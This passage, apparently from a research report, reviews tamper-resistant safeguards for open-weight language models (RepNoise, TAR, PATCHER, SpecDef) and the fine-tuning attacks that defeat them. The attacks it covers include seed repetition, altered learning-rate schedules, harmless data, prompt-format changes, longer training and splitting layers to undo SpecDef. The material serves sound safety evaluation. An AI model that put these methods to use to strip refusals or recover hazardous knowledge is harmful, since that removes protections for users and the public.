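This weakness matters for a phone assistant that can search the web or open files. An ordinary adapter won't teach the assistant about pathogens, but it might weaken the refusals that stop it from explaining a paper it has just found. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the paper doesn't need the assistant to find it, so the extra danger may be small. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because experts search more effectively than novices, and a model might too. As far as they know, nobody has tested this in large models. Until someone does, filtering is a poor reason to skip testing the refusals of an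 assistant with search.

### Judging a model without its safeguards

Another approach is to assume that people will remove the safeguards and ask how dangerous the model would then be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

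They used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on specialist questions with access to a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could browse. The released version had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. The altered model scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In tests by SecureBio,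 an outside organisation, the altered model was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that could also browse.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model improved slightly on professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, it solved nothing without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which the short specialised training didn't fix.

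OpenAI released the model partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But they warn against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. They also write that if AI keeps improving at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the "High" risk level, and that releasing models safely would then probably require new protections, such as TAR and self-destructing models.

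The study also suggests that mild filtering may have little effect. OpenAI had removed some hazardous documents from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss's biology scores were about what one would expect from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. A phone maker that filters its training data would therefore have to test whether the filter worked.

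### Worst-case testing in 2026

In July 2026, Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in such a release. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks, where they were comparable to open-weight models already available for download. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, but said this judgement would have to change as its models approached the frontier.

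The following month, the Chinese company Z.ai faced a harder case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for further testing and gave selected security partners access first. A researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Filtering is unpromising here because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, but a delay at least gives defenders time to fix the flaws.

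Concordia AI and Z.ai have since written guidelines that make the same pessimistic assumption about safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning. They recommend full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards, restricted or staged release for riskier models, and no release for models that cross a red line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

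A good worst-case test result would make it less alarming if a personal adapter weakened the model's refusals. If a well-funded team can't turn the base model into a serious biological or cyber threat, training an adapter on one person's reviews and messages almost certainly won't. The phone maker could then accept the biological and cyber risks without inspecting adapters, at least until it gave the assistant new tools or a stronger base model. It would have to run the test with search and any other tools switched on, since browsing accounted for much of the gain in OpenAI's biology results.

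The argument is much weaker for everyday harm. Thinking Machines had outside testers examine how its models respond to people at risk of suicide or eating disorders, but it ran only the weapons and cybersecurity tasks on the versions trained to comply. Comparing a model with others already available also makes more sense for attackers than for ordinary users. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts roughly 7,000 models that people have fine-tuned to lack safeguards. An attacker can switch to one of those models, but their existence does not protect a teenager whose phone assistant has started giving advice on self-harm.

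A phone maker that doesn't want to inspect adapters for this fault could use a separate guard model to screen requests and answers. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can easily switch off such a guard, but that it still helps prevent accidental misuse. A personal adapter changes only the assistant's weights, so the guard would keep working even if the assistant had stopped refusing. However, the guard would have to screen every conversation, and its false alarms would also affect people whose adapters were fine.

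## Does the protection survive small changes in fine-tuning?

Most of the evidence for RepNoise and TAR comes from the people who designed them. RepNoise kept the harm score at or below 0.13 in six attacks, and TAR held biosecurity accuracy to an average of 35.2 percent. For a phone maker to rely on such results instead of inspecting adapters, the results have to hold when somebody trains the model slightly differently, because training on ten million phones won't exactly match a laboratory's runs.

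In their durability study, Qi and colleagues tested whether the protection from RepNoise and TAR survives small changes in fine-tuning. They chose these two methods because their designers had stated clearly which attacks each defence should stop. They attacked the designers' released models only by fine-tuning and used about as much computing as the original attacks. Most of their tests stayed within the cases the original papers claimed to cover. They also asked both teams of designers to confirm that the implementations were correct. They tested RepNoise on harmful questions and TAR on biosecurity knowledge, but left out the version of TAR that protects refusals, partly because its designers had reported only a marginal benefit.

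TAR's designers released two biosecurity models, the original with the 2024 paper and a corrected version in October 2024. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the corrected version.

### Running the same attack again

The random seed of a training run determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. The RepNoise software always used the same order and generated answers by picking the most probable token each time, so an attack gave the same result every time it was run. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with those settings. They then shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times with different seeds.

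At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The published scores were within the range of the five runs, so the original result was genuine, but other runs gave very different results.

TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from its paper. According to the paper, two of them left biosecurity accuracy at about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, and the third raised it to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three raised accuracy above 60 percent at least once. The model scored about 70 percent before hardening, so these runs recovered most of what TAR was supposed to withhold.

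Repetition helps an attacker a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 30 percent of the time has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five independent attempts. The attacker can test each resulting model with a few questions, keep one that answers, and delete the rest.

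A developer can easily miss the problem, because a single test of that attack would make the defence look successful 70 percent of the time. Even if a defence holds in five out of five runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45 percent, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 runs without a failure.

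Unlike the attacker, someone who accidentally trains an adapter on data that can break the safeguard isn't searching for a bad seed. If their phone trained only once, their risk in this example would be 30 percent. But a phone that retrains every week may use a new seed each time. If it does, and the outcomes are independent, 83 percent of such users would have had at least one faulty adapter after five weeks. Their phones wouldn't selectively keep the faulty adapters, but without inspection they couldn't detect and remove them either.

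### Training software and learning-rate schedules

Two programs can carry out the same attack, with the same data and learning rate, and get different results. Qi and colleagues replaced the custom training code in the RepNoise and TAR projects with standard Hugging Face software. Attacks on both defenses then succeeded more consistently, and those on RepNoise left the model about as harmful as the undefended one.

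For RepNoise, part of the explanation may be a mistake in the original attack code. The code trained the model to predict not only the answers but also the questions and the filler tokens used to pad short examples, which wasted some of the attacker's training. The version by Qi and colleagues trained only on the answers.

They also found that 75.3 percent of the questions in the RepNoise test set, which were meant to be new, appeared in the data used for hardening and attack. To see whether this mattered, they assembled 4,986 fresh attack examples and 699 fresh test questions, with no overlap between any of the sets. The RepNoise model did no better than the undefended one on these either.

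One of the original attacks on TAR succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. Qi and colleagues changed only its learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during a run, and the attack then recovered most of the biosecurity knowledge every time. The new schedule required no extra computing. TAR's designers had tested 28 attacks with a range of schedules, but they had not tried this one.

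### Why TAR resisted some attacks

To find the reason, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during several attacks. In the attacks that TAR sometimes resisted, the loss rose sharply within the first few steps. The gradients were very large then, so the weight updates were probably big enough to damage the model. With the new schedule, training remained stable and the loss fell smoothly to about zero. In the attack that TAR's designers had presented as evidence of its strength, the loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps.

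So TAR's protection seems to have depended on training becoming unstable at the start, not on the knowledge being gone. An attacker who starts fine-tuning more slowly can still recover it.

TAR's own training may have encouraged this. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six biosecurity attacks during hardening, all with the same kind of schedule. The outer loop rewarded the model for being safe after those attacks, however it achieved this. One way is to make the first few fine-tuning steps go badly, and the simulations did not favor defenses that would also work against other schedules.

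This is poor protection for personal adapters. Training software often includes features that keep the first steps stable, so a phone maker's own software might defeat TAR unintentionally. Without those features, the instability might spoil harmless training. TAR's designers showed that a hardened model could learn economics, but they trained it at a tenth of the lower of the two learning rates used in most of their attacks, so their test doesn't show how harmless training would go at the higher rates.

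### Harmless data that restored harmful abilities

Qi and colleagues propose a simple test of whether a method has removed information from a model. If the information is gone, training on data that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. RepNoise and TAR both failed this test.

The RepNoise tests used two sets of 100 examples, neither containing a harmful request. One set gave the model a new persona that obeys every instruction. The other contained ordinary questions and answers from Alpaca, a general dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. After training on either set, the RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions. The runs made 25 passes over the examples and used less than half the computing of the larger attacks in the original paper.

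Many people's message histories would supply more than one hundred examples, but the examples in this experiment weren't typical. Qi and colleagues selected the Alpaca set using other researchers' method for finding harmless examples that damage refusals. When they tested the model on the persona set, they also put instructions to be obedient in the prompt. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information, but weaker evidence about what would happen to someone who trains an adapter on their film reviews.

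Researchers tested TAR by training the model on text that TAR's designers had set aside as knowledge to preserve. With the more stable schedule, this restored most of the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions, whichever training software they used. The preserved text should have contained nothing that TAR was meant to withhold. However, a language model had separated it from the hazardous text and may have made mistakes, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the model relearned the withheld knowledge from misclassified text.

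In some runs, training the TAR model on biology text also restored its accuracy on questions about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Biology text is very unlikely to teach a model about computer security, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge, and training made it usable again.

### A different prompt format

Changing the prompt format recovered some of the suppressed knowledge from the original release of TAR, without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text, then checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that Llama 3 normally uses. The model then replied in sentences, so people and, separately, GPT-4o judged which answer it had chosen. Accuracy was above 45 percent by either method, compared with about 25 percent on the standard test.

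Language models often receive a special token at the start of a text. Adding this one token to the plain-text questions raised the original release's accuracy from 24.0 to 39.8 percent.

A phone assistant normally receives its prompts in chat format, so the standard test had used a format that users would rarely encounter. The corrected release doesn't have this weakness. Its accuracy stayed between 24 and 28 percent in all four formats that Qi and colleagues scored by the probabilities of the answer letters, and the chat format no longer produced better answers when people or GPT-4o judged them.

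### What TAR did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues measured their biosecurity model's general ability mainly with MMLU. Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests, and the table gives some of their results in percent. Lower scores are better in the last two rows.

| Test | No defence | TAR, original release | TAR, corrected release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
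| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

MMLU scores showed little of the damage because the test only requires a model to choose a letter. The other tests of ability require a model to write several coherent sentences or a working program, and the TAR models often produced nonsense on them. One answer to a school mathematics problem about selling duck eggs began with a few sensible words and then turned into fragments of code and foreign languages.

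Removing hazardous text from the training data fixed the leak through the chat format, but it also made the corrected release much worse at answering harmless biology questions. When Qi and colleagues asked it 100 such questions written by GPT-4o, such as "What is microbiology?", it often replied with gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a separate language model. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the original release and 16.4 for the corrected one.

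These scores are fairly favorable to TAR because Qi and colleagues tested the models with and without the marker at the start of the text and reported the better result for each benchmark. The corrected release scored zero on programming with the marker and 21.1 percent without it, but its MT-Bench rating for conversation was 5.3 out of 10 with the marker and 2.3 without. The undefended model's scores changed much less. A phone maker would have to choose one format and accept its effect on the assistant's other abilities.

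SORRY-Bench contains 450 harmful requests in 45 categories. The corrected release complied with 32.2 percent of them, about ten percentage points more than the undefended model. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's additional training may have made the model forget some of its refusal training. Before anyone attached a personal adapter, withholding biosecurity knowledge had therefore already weakened the ordinary refusals that protect phone users, and a developer who tested only for biosecurity knowledge would not have noticed.

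### What averages can hide

TAR's main result was an average over all the attacks its designers tried. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined included 28 biosecurity attacks, of which 20 were variations on the same basic attack with the same dataset and only two used LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA largely broke TAR's protection. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by comparing two attacks that differed only in that one changed every weight and the other trained a LoRA adapter. The adapter was enough to recover most of the knowledge.

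A simple example shows how little this affects the average. Suppose the two LoRA attacks each bring accuracy up to 60 percent, while the other 26 bring it to 30 percent. The average is

(2 × 60 + 26 × 30) / 28 ≈ 32 percent

which looks close to guessing. If half the attacks had used LoRA, the average would have been 45 percent, with no change in the model. The average depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind the testers happened to include.

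Personal adapters use LoRA, so a phone maker should care most about the two LoRA attacks in this example, yet they have almost no effect on the headline figure. Although TAR's two LoRA attacks used hazardous biology text, which is unlike anyone's messages, they changed the model in the same way as a personal adapter.

Averaging over random seeds can also hide failures. If three runs of an attack reach 25, 25 and 61 percent, they average 37 percent, but an attacker will use the model that scored 61. Qi and colleagues therefore want developers to report the worst result over several seeds when they claim that a defence withstands attack.

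An average is more useful for accidents, provided it reflects what users do. A phone maker would want to know how often refusals fail when its own software trains LoRA adapters on histories like its customers'. None of the 28 attacks was designed to measure that.

### How the designers responded

Rosati and colleagues warned in the RepNoise paper that a high enough learning rate could overcome the defence, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge this. But Qi and colleagues' repeated runs broke RepNoise at two of the three learning rates in the RepNoise paper's main results, where it had appeared to work, so the warning doesn't explain those failures.

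Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, also included the released RepNoise model in their refusal experiments. Their attacks raised the average jailbreak success rate against it from 18.8 to 74.5 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for an ordinary Llama 3 model after the same attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the RepNoise model was built on the older Llama 2, but there is no sign of much protection.

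By 2026, the weakness was well established. Li and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in learning rate among RepNoise's notable limitations. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods or changes to model architecture may work better than some of the approaches researchers had been pursuing.

Tamirisa and colleagues posted their TAR paper in August 2024 and the current version in February 2025, two months after Qi and colleagues posted their criticisms. The current version describes two errors. A dataset meant to teach the model what to preserve contained a good deal of the hazardous material that TAR was supposed to suppress. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new models, which solved the problem with chat prompts.

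The other error involved the order of the training examples. Software that distributes training across several processors had overridden the seeds that the designers chose, so every order used in the final tests had also occurred in the simulated attacks used to harden TAR. After fixing this, the designers found the same variation between 1,000-step attacks that Qi and colleagues had reported.

The designers also narrowed their claim from resisting attacks of up to 5,000 steps, in the version that Qi and colleagues tested, to resisting attacks of hundreds of steps in the current version. Their main tests now use 500 steps. They say the results over 500 steps were consistent across different orders for nearly all of their attacks.

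The narrower claim, which covers 500 steps, could still be useful for personal adapters. At 64 examples per step, 500 steps process 32,000 examples, far more than the 1,215 in the iPhone run on 405 reviews. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results don't directly refute a claim about 500. But the current tests still don't include the schedule that worked so reliably against TAR, and the designers still report uneven resistance to LoRA. The narrower claim therefore offers little reassurance to a phone maker whose customers will all be training LoRA adapters.

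An independent study also found TAR unreliable. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's-style engineering thesis at MIT, tested full fine-tuning and methods that train only a small number of weights. TAR made the model harder to tamper with than one without a safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. Zhang considers this a critical risk, since an attacker needs only one success.

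Qi and colleagues accept that RepNoise and TAR may make some attacks harder, and they ask designers to specify whether a defence is meant to withstand attackers or only harmless fine-tuning. For personal adapters, the claim would be that the model keeps its refusals after harmless fine-tuning. A phone maker could test this by training a few thousand adapters with its own software and counting how many remove the refusals. Neither the original papers nor the re-evaluation included this test.

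## Does it survive a wider search and longer training?

Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024, with small changes to the original attacks. Two larger studies from 2026 give little evidence that newer methods last longer. Researchers in one study searched for the training settings that did the most damage to each model, and those in the other trained the models for longer.

### Searching for the worst settings

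For *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were hardened versions of the same Llama chat model, published by the designers of each defence. The attacks covered nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated accidents by training on harmless data, with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights.

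Hossain and colleagues used a search program to try 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, 7,560 trials in all. They then took the most harmful result within their 10 percent cap on lost ability. When they removed the cap, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 percent to 18 percent.

All 21 models had at least one serious weakness, with worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging method was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed every weight and 0.81 through LoRA, so training only a small adapter hardly limited the damage. In a smaller set of tests, larger models did no better. A 70-billion-weight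 Llama model reached 0.93 after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples.

Of the hardened models that Hossain and colleagues discuss in detail, TAR had the lowest worst-case score, 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any tampering, TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against the undefended model's 0.45. About eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. StrongREJECT also gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so part of TAR's advantage may just reflect its lower capability.

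The results on harmless data are more encouraging. One of the five defences, CRL, builds on circuit breaking and trains the model to keep its activations on harmful and harmless text far apart. After harmless fine-tuning, it scored 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Both scores come from the most harmful settings the search found, so a typical user's training run should do less damage. CRL made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, where its worst-case score was 0.87.

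### Defences tuned for a weaker attack

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves on each of three models with eight billion weights, using the settings from the original papers. On two of the models, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune all ended within 0.04 of the undefended harm score, averaged over the malicious attacks. TAR lowered this average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, and still left the average harm score at 0.70 or more.

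Settings chosen for one model may work badly for another, so this comparison could be unfair to the defences. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned them against a weakened LoRA attack of at most 64 steps on data that was only 2 percent harmful, then searched again for the best attack on the tuned model.

Tuning helped, though unevenly. Under the weakened attack, Booster's harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. The harm score for the tested version of TAR fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama chat model. The tuned defences also usually reduced the model's general ability less than the default ones did. But against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version still had a harm score of at least 0.82.

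The weakened attack is the more interesting of the two for a phone maker, because 2 percent of a 400-record history is eight harmful records, a plausible number for an ordinary person. The result on Qwen3-8B is therefore the best evidence in the study that hardening can work under mild conditions. But it comes from one model out of three, and a phone maker would have to repeat the tuning on its own model to know which result it would get.

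TamperBench mostly tests whether models keep refusing, so it has little bearing on O'Brien and colleagues' approach of filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Its results also don't suggest that choosing a different model would avoid the problem. Among the Qwen models, the chat-trained versions were slightly less harmful after attack than the base versions, but among the Llama models the base versions were less harmful.

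### Training for longer

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They hardened each of four chat models with each of six defences, then used LoRA to train every hardened model on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. Each run made three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps, and they measured harm and general ability at 21 points during the run. They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on hardened models.

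The six defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. The last two train the model to keep its safeguards when its weights change slightly. VAA also emphasises the examples on which the model does worst.

All 72 runs made the model more harmful. StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because most of the hardened models started near zero and could hardly score lower. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

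The defences also did little to delay the harm. In most runs, harm rose during the first pass over the data, about as early as it did in the undefended model. The attacked models often remained useful. With Vaccine, Llama-2's harm score rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its average on four general tests rose from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse under harmful training, but the Zephyr model it was applied to went from 0.028 to 0.521 on the harm scale and lost only about seven points of general ability.

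The clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harm score never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defense reduced the model's general ability, which started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. On Qwen3-8B, VAA ended with a harm score of 0.241, but its ability had dropped to 0.255, close to chance on four-option questions, leaving the model nearly useless to both attackers and ordinary phone users.

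Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with one random seed and used only one dataset. Qi and colleagues found that the seed alone can decide whether an attack works, so any one of the 72 results could be misleading, though chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. RepNoise and TAR were not among the six defences. VAA on Zephyr might still fail if someone trained for more than three passes.

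### Four ways to prepare for an attacker

The same paper sorts fifteen defences by the loss each minimises and argues that they all share a weakness. Every defence starts from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which combines the prediction loss on refusals with the loss on harmless tasks (L_c). Each then adds or changes something to deal with a future attacker. In the table, θ is the weights at release, L_h is the loss on harmful answers, R is a penalty, and α, β and λ are constants.

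| Template | Loss | Examples | What the defence prepares for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max over small changes δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | Changes up to a certain size |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ) | RepNoise | Harmful information in the form the model holds it at release |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Attacks like the simulated one |
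| Coupling | L_align(θ) + a term linking harmful and harmless learning | SEAM, SDD | Training that leaves the link in place |

The categories overlap a little. The paper lists AntiDote under the first template in its table and under look-ahead in its text.

In each case, training can only penalise failures at the weights where it computes the loss. Suppose a defence keeps refusals intact for every change to the weights of length 1 or less, and an attack moves the weights 0.01 per step in a steady direction. After 100 steps the model leaves the region the defence covered, and the training loss doesn't constrain how it behaves there. A defender can enlarge the region or simulate a longer attack, but must eventually stop and release the model, and the attacker then chooses how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues compare this with earlier research on attacks that alter a model's inputs, which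 advises testers to double an attack's length and see whether it does better, because few real attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

This argument explains why nobody should expect a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that every such defence must fail. Protection can extend beyond the conditions of training. Henderson and colleagues simulated 16 steps, and the protection on their very small model lasted for 1,000. Only the experiments showed that protection usually runs out on larger models. The argument is also weaker when the defender controls how long training runs, as a phone maker does when customers use its software.

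### A longer simulation

Simulating longer attacks during training helps up to a point. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, PATCHER simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total shift in the weights. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to keep refusing with that shift added. Reusing each simulated attack many times makes long simulations practical, and hardening a model this way took about twice as long as ordinary refusal training.

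The designers attacked a model of 1.5 billion weights by training it for 2,000 steps on data that was one-fifth harmful. The PATCHER model then gave fully harmful answers to 18.2 percent of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 56.0 percent for ordinary refusal training and 91.2 percent for TAR in their implementation. PATCHER's protection therefore lasted much longer than the simulated attack, at least against harmful examples from the same collection it was trained on. When the attack used a different collection, the rates were 71.4 percent for PATCHER and 76.1 percent for ordinary refusal training.

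Increasing the simulation from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but going further added little. PATCHER also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Its designers offer a mathematical reason for simulating longer attacks. They bound the relative error in the direction of each hardening step by roughly

η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

where η is the learning rate, T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term remains even when the simulation is as long as the attack, and it grows with the attack's length. The formula is only an upper limit, so the true error could be much smaller, but it gives no reason to think that simulation can keep up with an attacker indefinitely.

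These results come from the defences' own designers. None of the newer defences in these studies has yet shown lasting resistance in outside tests while keeping normal general ability.

### Reported steps and measured steps

Casper and colleagues point out that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, although the best defences last only several hundred steps in outside tests. In a November 2025 talk, Casper was more pessimistic, saying that current techniques resist "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best".

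The gap may be smaller than it looks, because 10,000 examples make only 156 steps at 64 examples per step. TamperBench repeats the comparison but describes both sides in steps, which loses the distinction between examples and steps. Some claims were about steps, though, including the 5,000 steps that TAR's designers originally claimed.

The most direct comparison is in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, where Rosati and colleagues re-tested ten earlier defences. They counted the steps an attack needed to raise accuracy on the WMDP biology questions above 60 percent. The table gives averages over three seeds for three of their five learning rates.

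| Model | Lowest rate | Second-lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | Not tested | Not tested | 126 |

TAR slowed the attack. Where the attack succeeded, it took three to seven times as many steps as on the undefended model, and at the lowest learning rate the TAR model was still at 31 percent when the run ended. An attacker can get past that by raising the learning rate, but someone whose phone trains at a low rate wouldn't. A designer's claim that the model resists tampering and an outsider's finding that it doesn't can therefore both be accurate.

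The last row is the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data and reported to resist 10,000 steps. The two studies used different settings, and the standard biology questions are easy to game, so the 126-step result doesn't refute the original claim. But it suggests that filtering's advantage over hardening depends heavily on how one measures it. In any case, O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more.

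### Scoring the whole attack

A step count also depends on where the tester draws the line. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score that covers the whole attack, called the tamper resistance integral. They pause the attack every 100 steps, measure the model's safety and its general ability, multiply the two, and add up the products over time:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt, for t from 0 to T

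T is the length of the attack, and safety is one minus the accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The published scores run from 0 to 1, so they have evidently been divided by T.

Two models could each have a constant ability of 0.6 and a safety score that drops from 0.7 to 0.35 during a 500-step attack. The integral is 0.38 if the drop comes at step 400 and 0.23 if it comes at step 50. Both models would score the same on a test at the end of the attack, and an attacker would rate them equally, but the difference matters to someone whose training stops after 300 steps.

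Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models under full fine-tuning, and the top two had no tamper-resistant training. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, and a version of Llama 3 hardened with latent adversarial training, which exposes a model to harmful disturbances of its activations, scored 0.321. The 0.005 difference is no real advantage, since changing the number of examples per step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

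TAR came last, with 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its high average safety score of 0.917 means it got only about 8 percent of four-option questions right, while guessing would get 25 percent. The model was probably failing to give usable answers at all, which fits its average ability score of 0.144.

### What the theory rules out

The experiments leave open whether someone could still invent a defence that lasts. Rosati and colleagues approach this by asking what makes training slow. One standard result says that gradient descent, with a well-chosen learning rate, needs at most about

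k = (L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ / ε)²

steps to bring the slope of the loss below a small value ε. L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move, and ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to a solution.

A defender could try to trap training at a bad solution, start the model further from a good one, or raise the curvature. Rosati and colleagues consider the first two unpromising, which leaves curvature. Bad traps seem to be rare in large networks and very hard to find, and a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks.

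Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs b · a · x, with a and b both equal to 1. Changing a to 1,000 and b to 0.001 leaves every output the same. But a small change in b now moves the output 1,000 times as far, and for a squared-error loss the curvature along b is a million times higher. Any ordinary learning rate overshoots, and a rate low enough to be stable makes changes too small to matter. SpecDef does the same to a few of a model's weight matrices. It multiplies their strongest components by a large number and adds a layer after each matrix to cancel the effect.

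In their tests with a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore an eight-billion-weight model's biology knowledge wrecked the model, after about 13 steps on average. The same multiplier defeated LoRA attacks on a model of 20 billion weights. General benchmark scores changed by at most one point, even with much larger multipliers. But too small a multiplier can backfire. At 1,000, the LoRA attack on the larger model reached a high harm score after about 16 steps instead of 580, although at least one of those runs had also damaged the model's output.

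Phone makers could not use SpecDef for personal adapters because it also blocks harmless training. Of the four conditions for a hardened model, it meets resistance and stability but not trainability.

It also fails against an informed attacker, and the paper proves that this is hard to avoid. One theorem shows that if the data are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals much, a change that preserves the model's behaviour can raise the curvature without limit only by acting on the weight matrices. A second theorem shows how to undo such a change. An attacker can reduce the largest multiplier in the matrices from M to M^(1/k) by replacing each layer with k layers. With k = 3, a multiplier of a million becomes 100.

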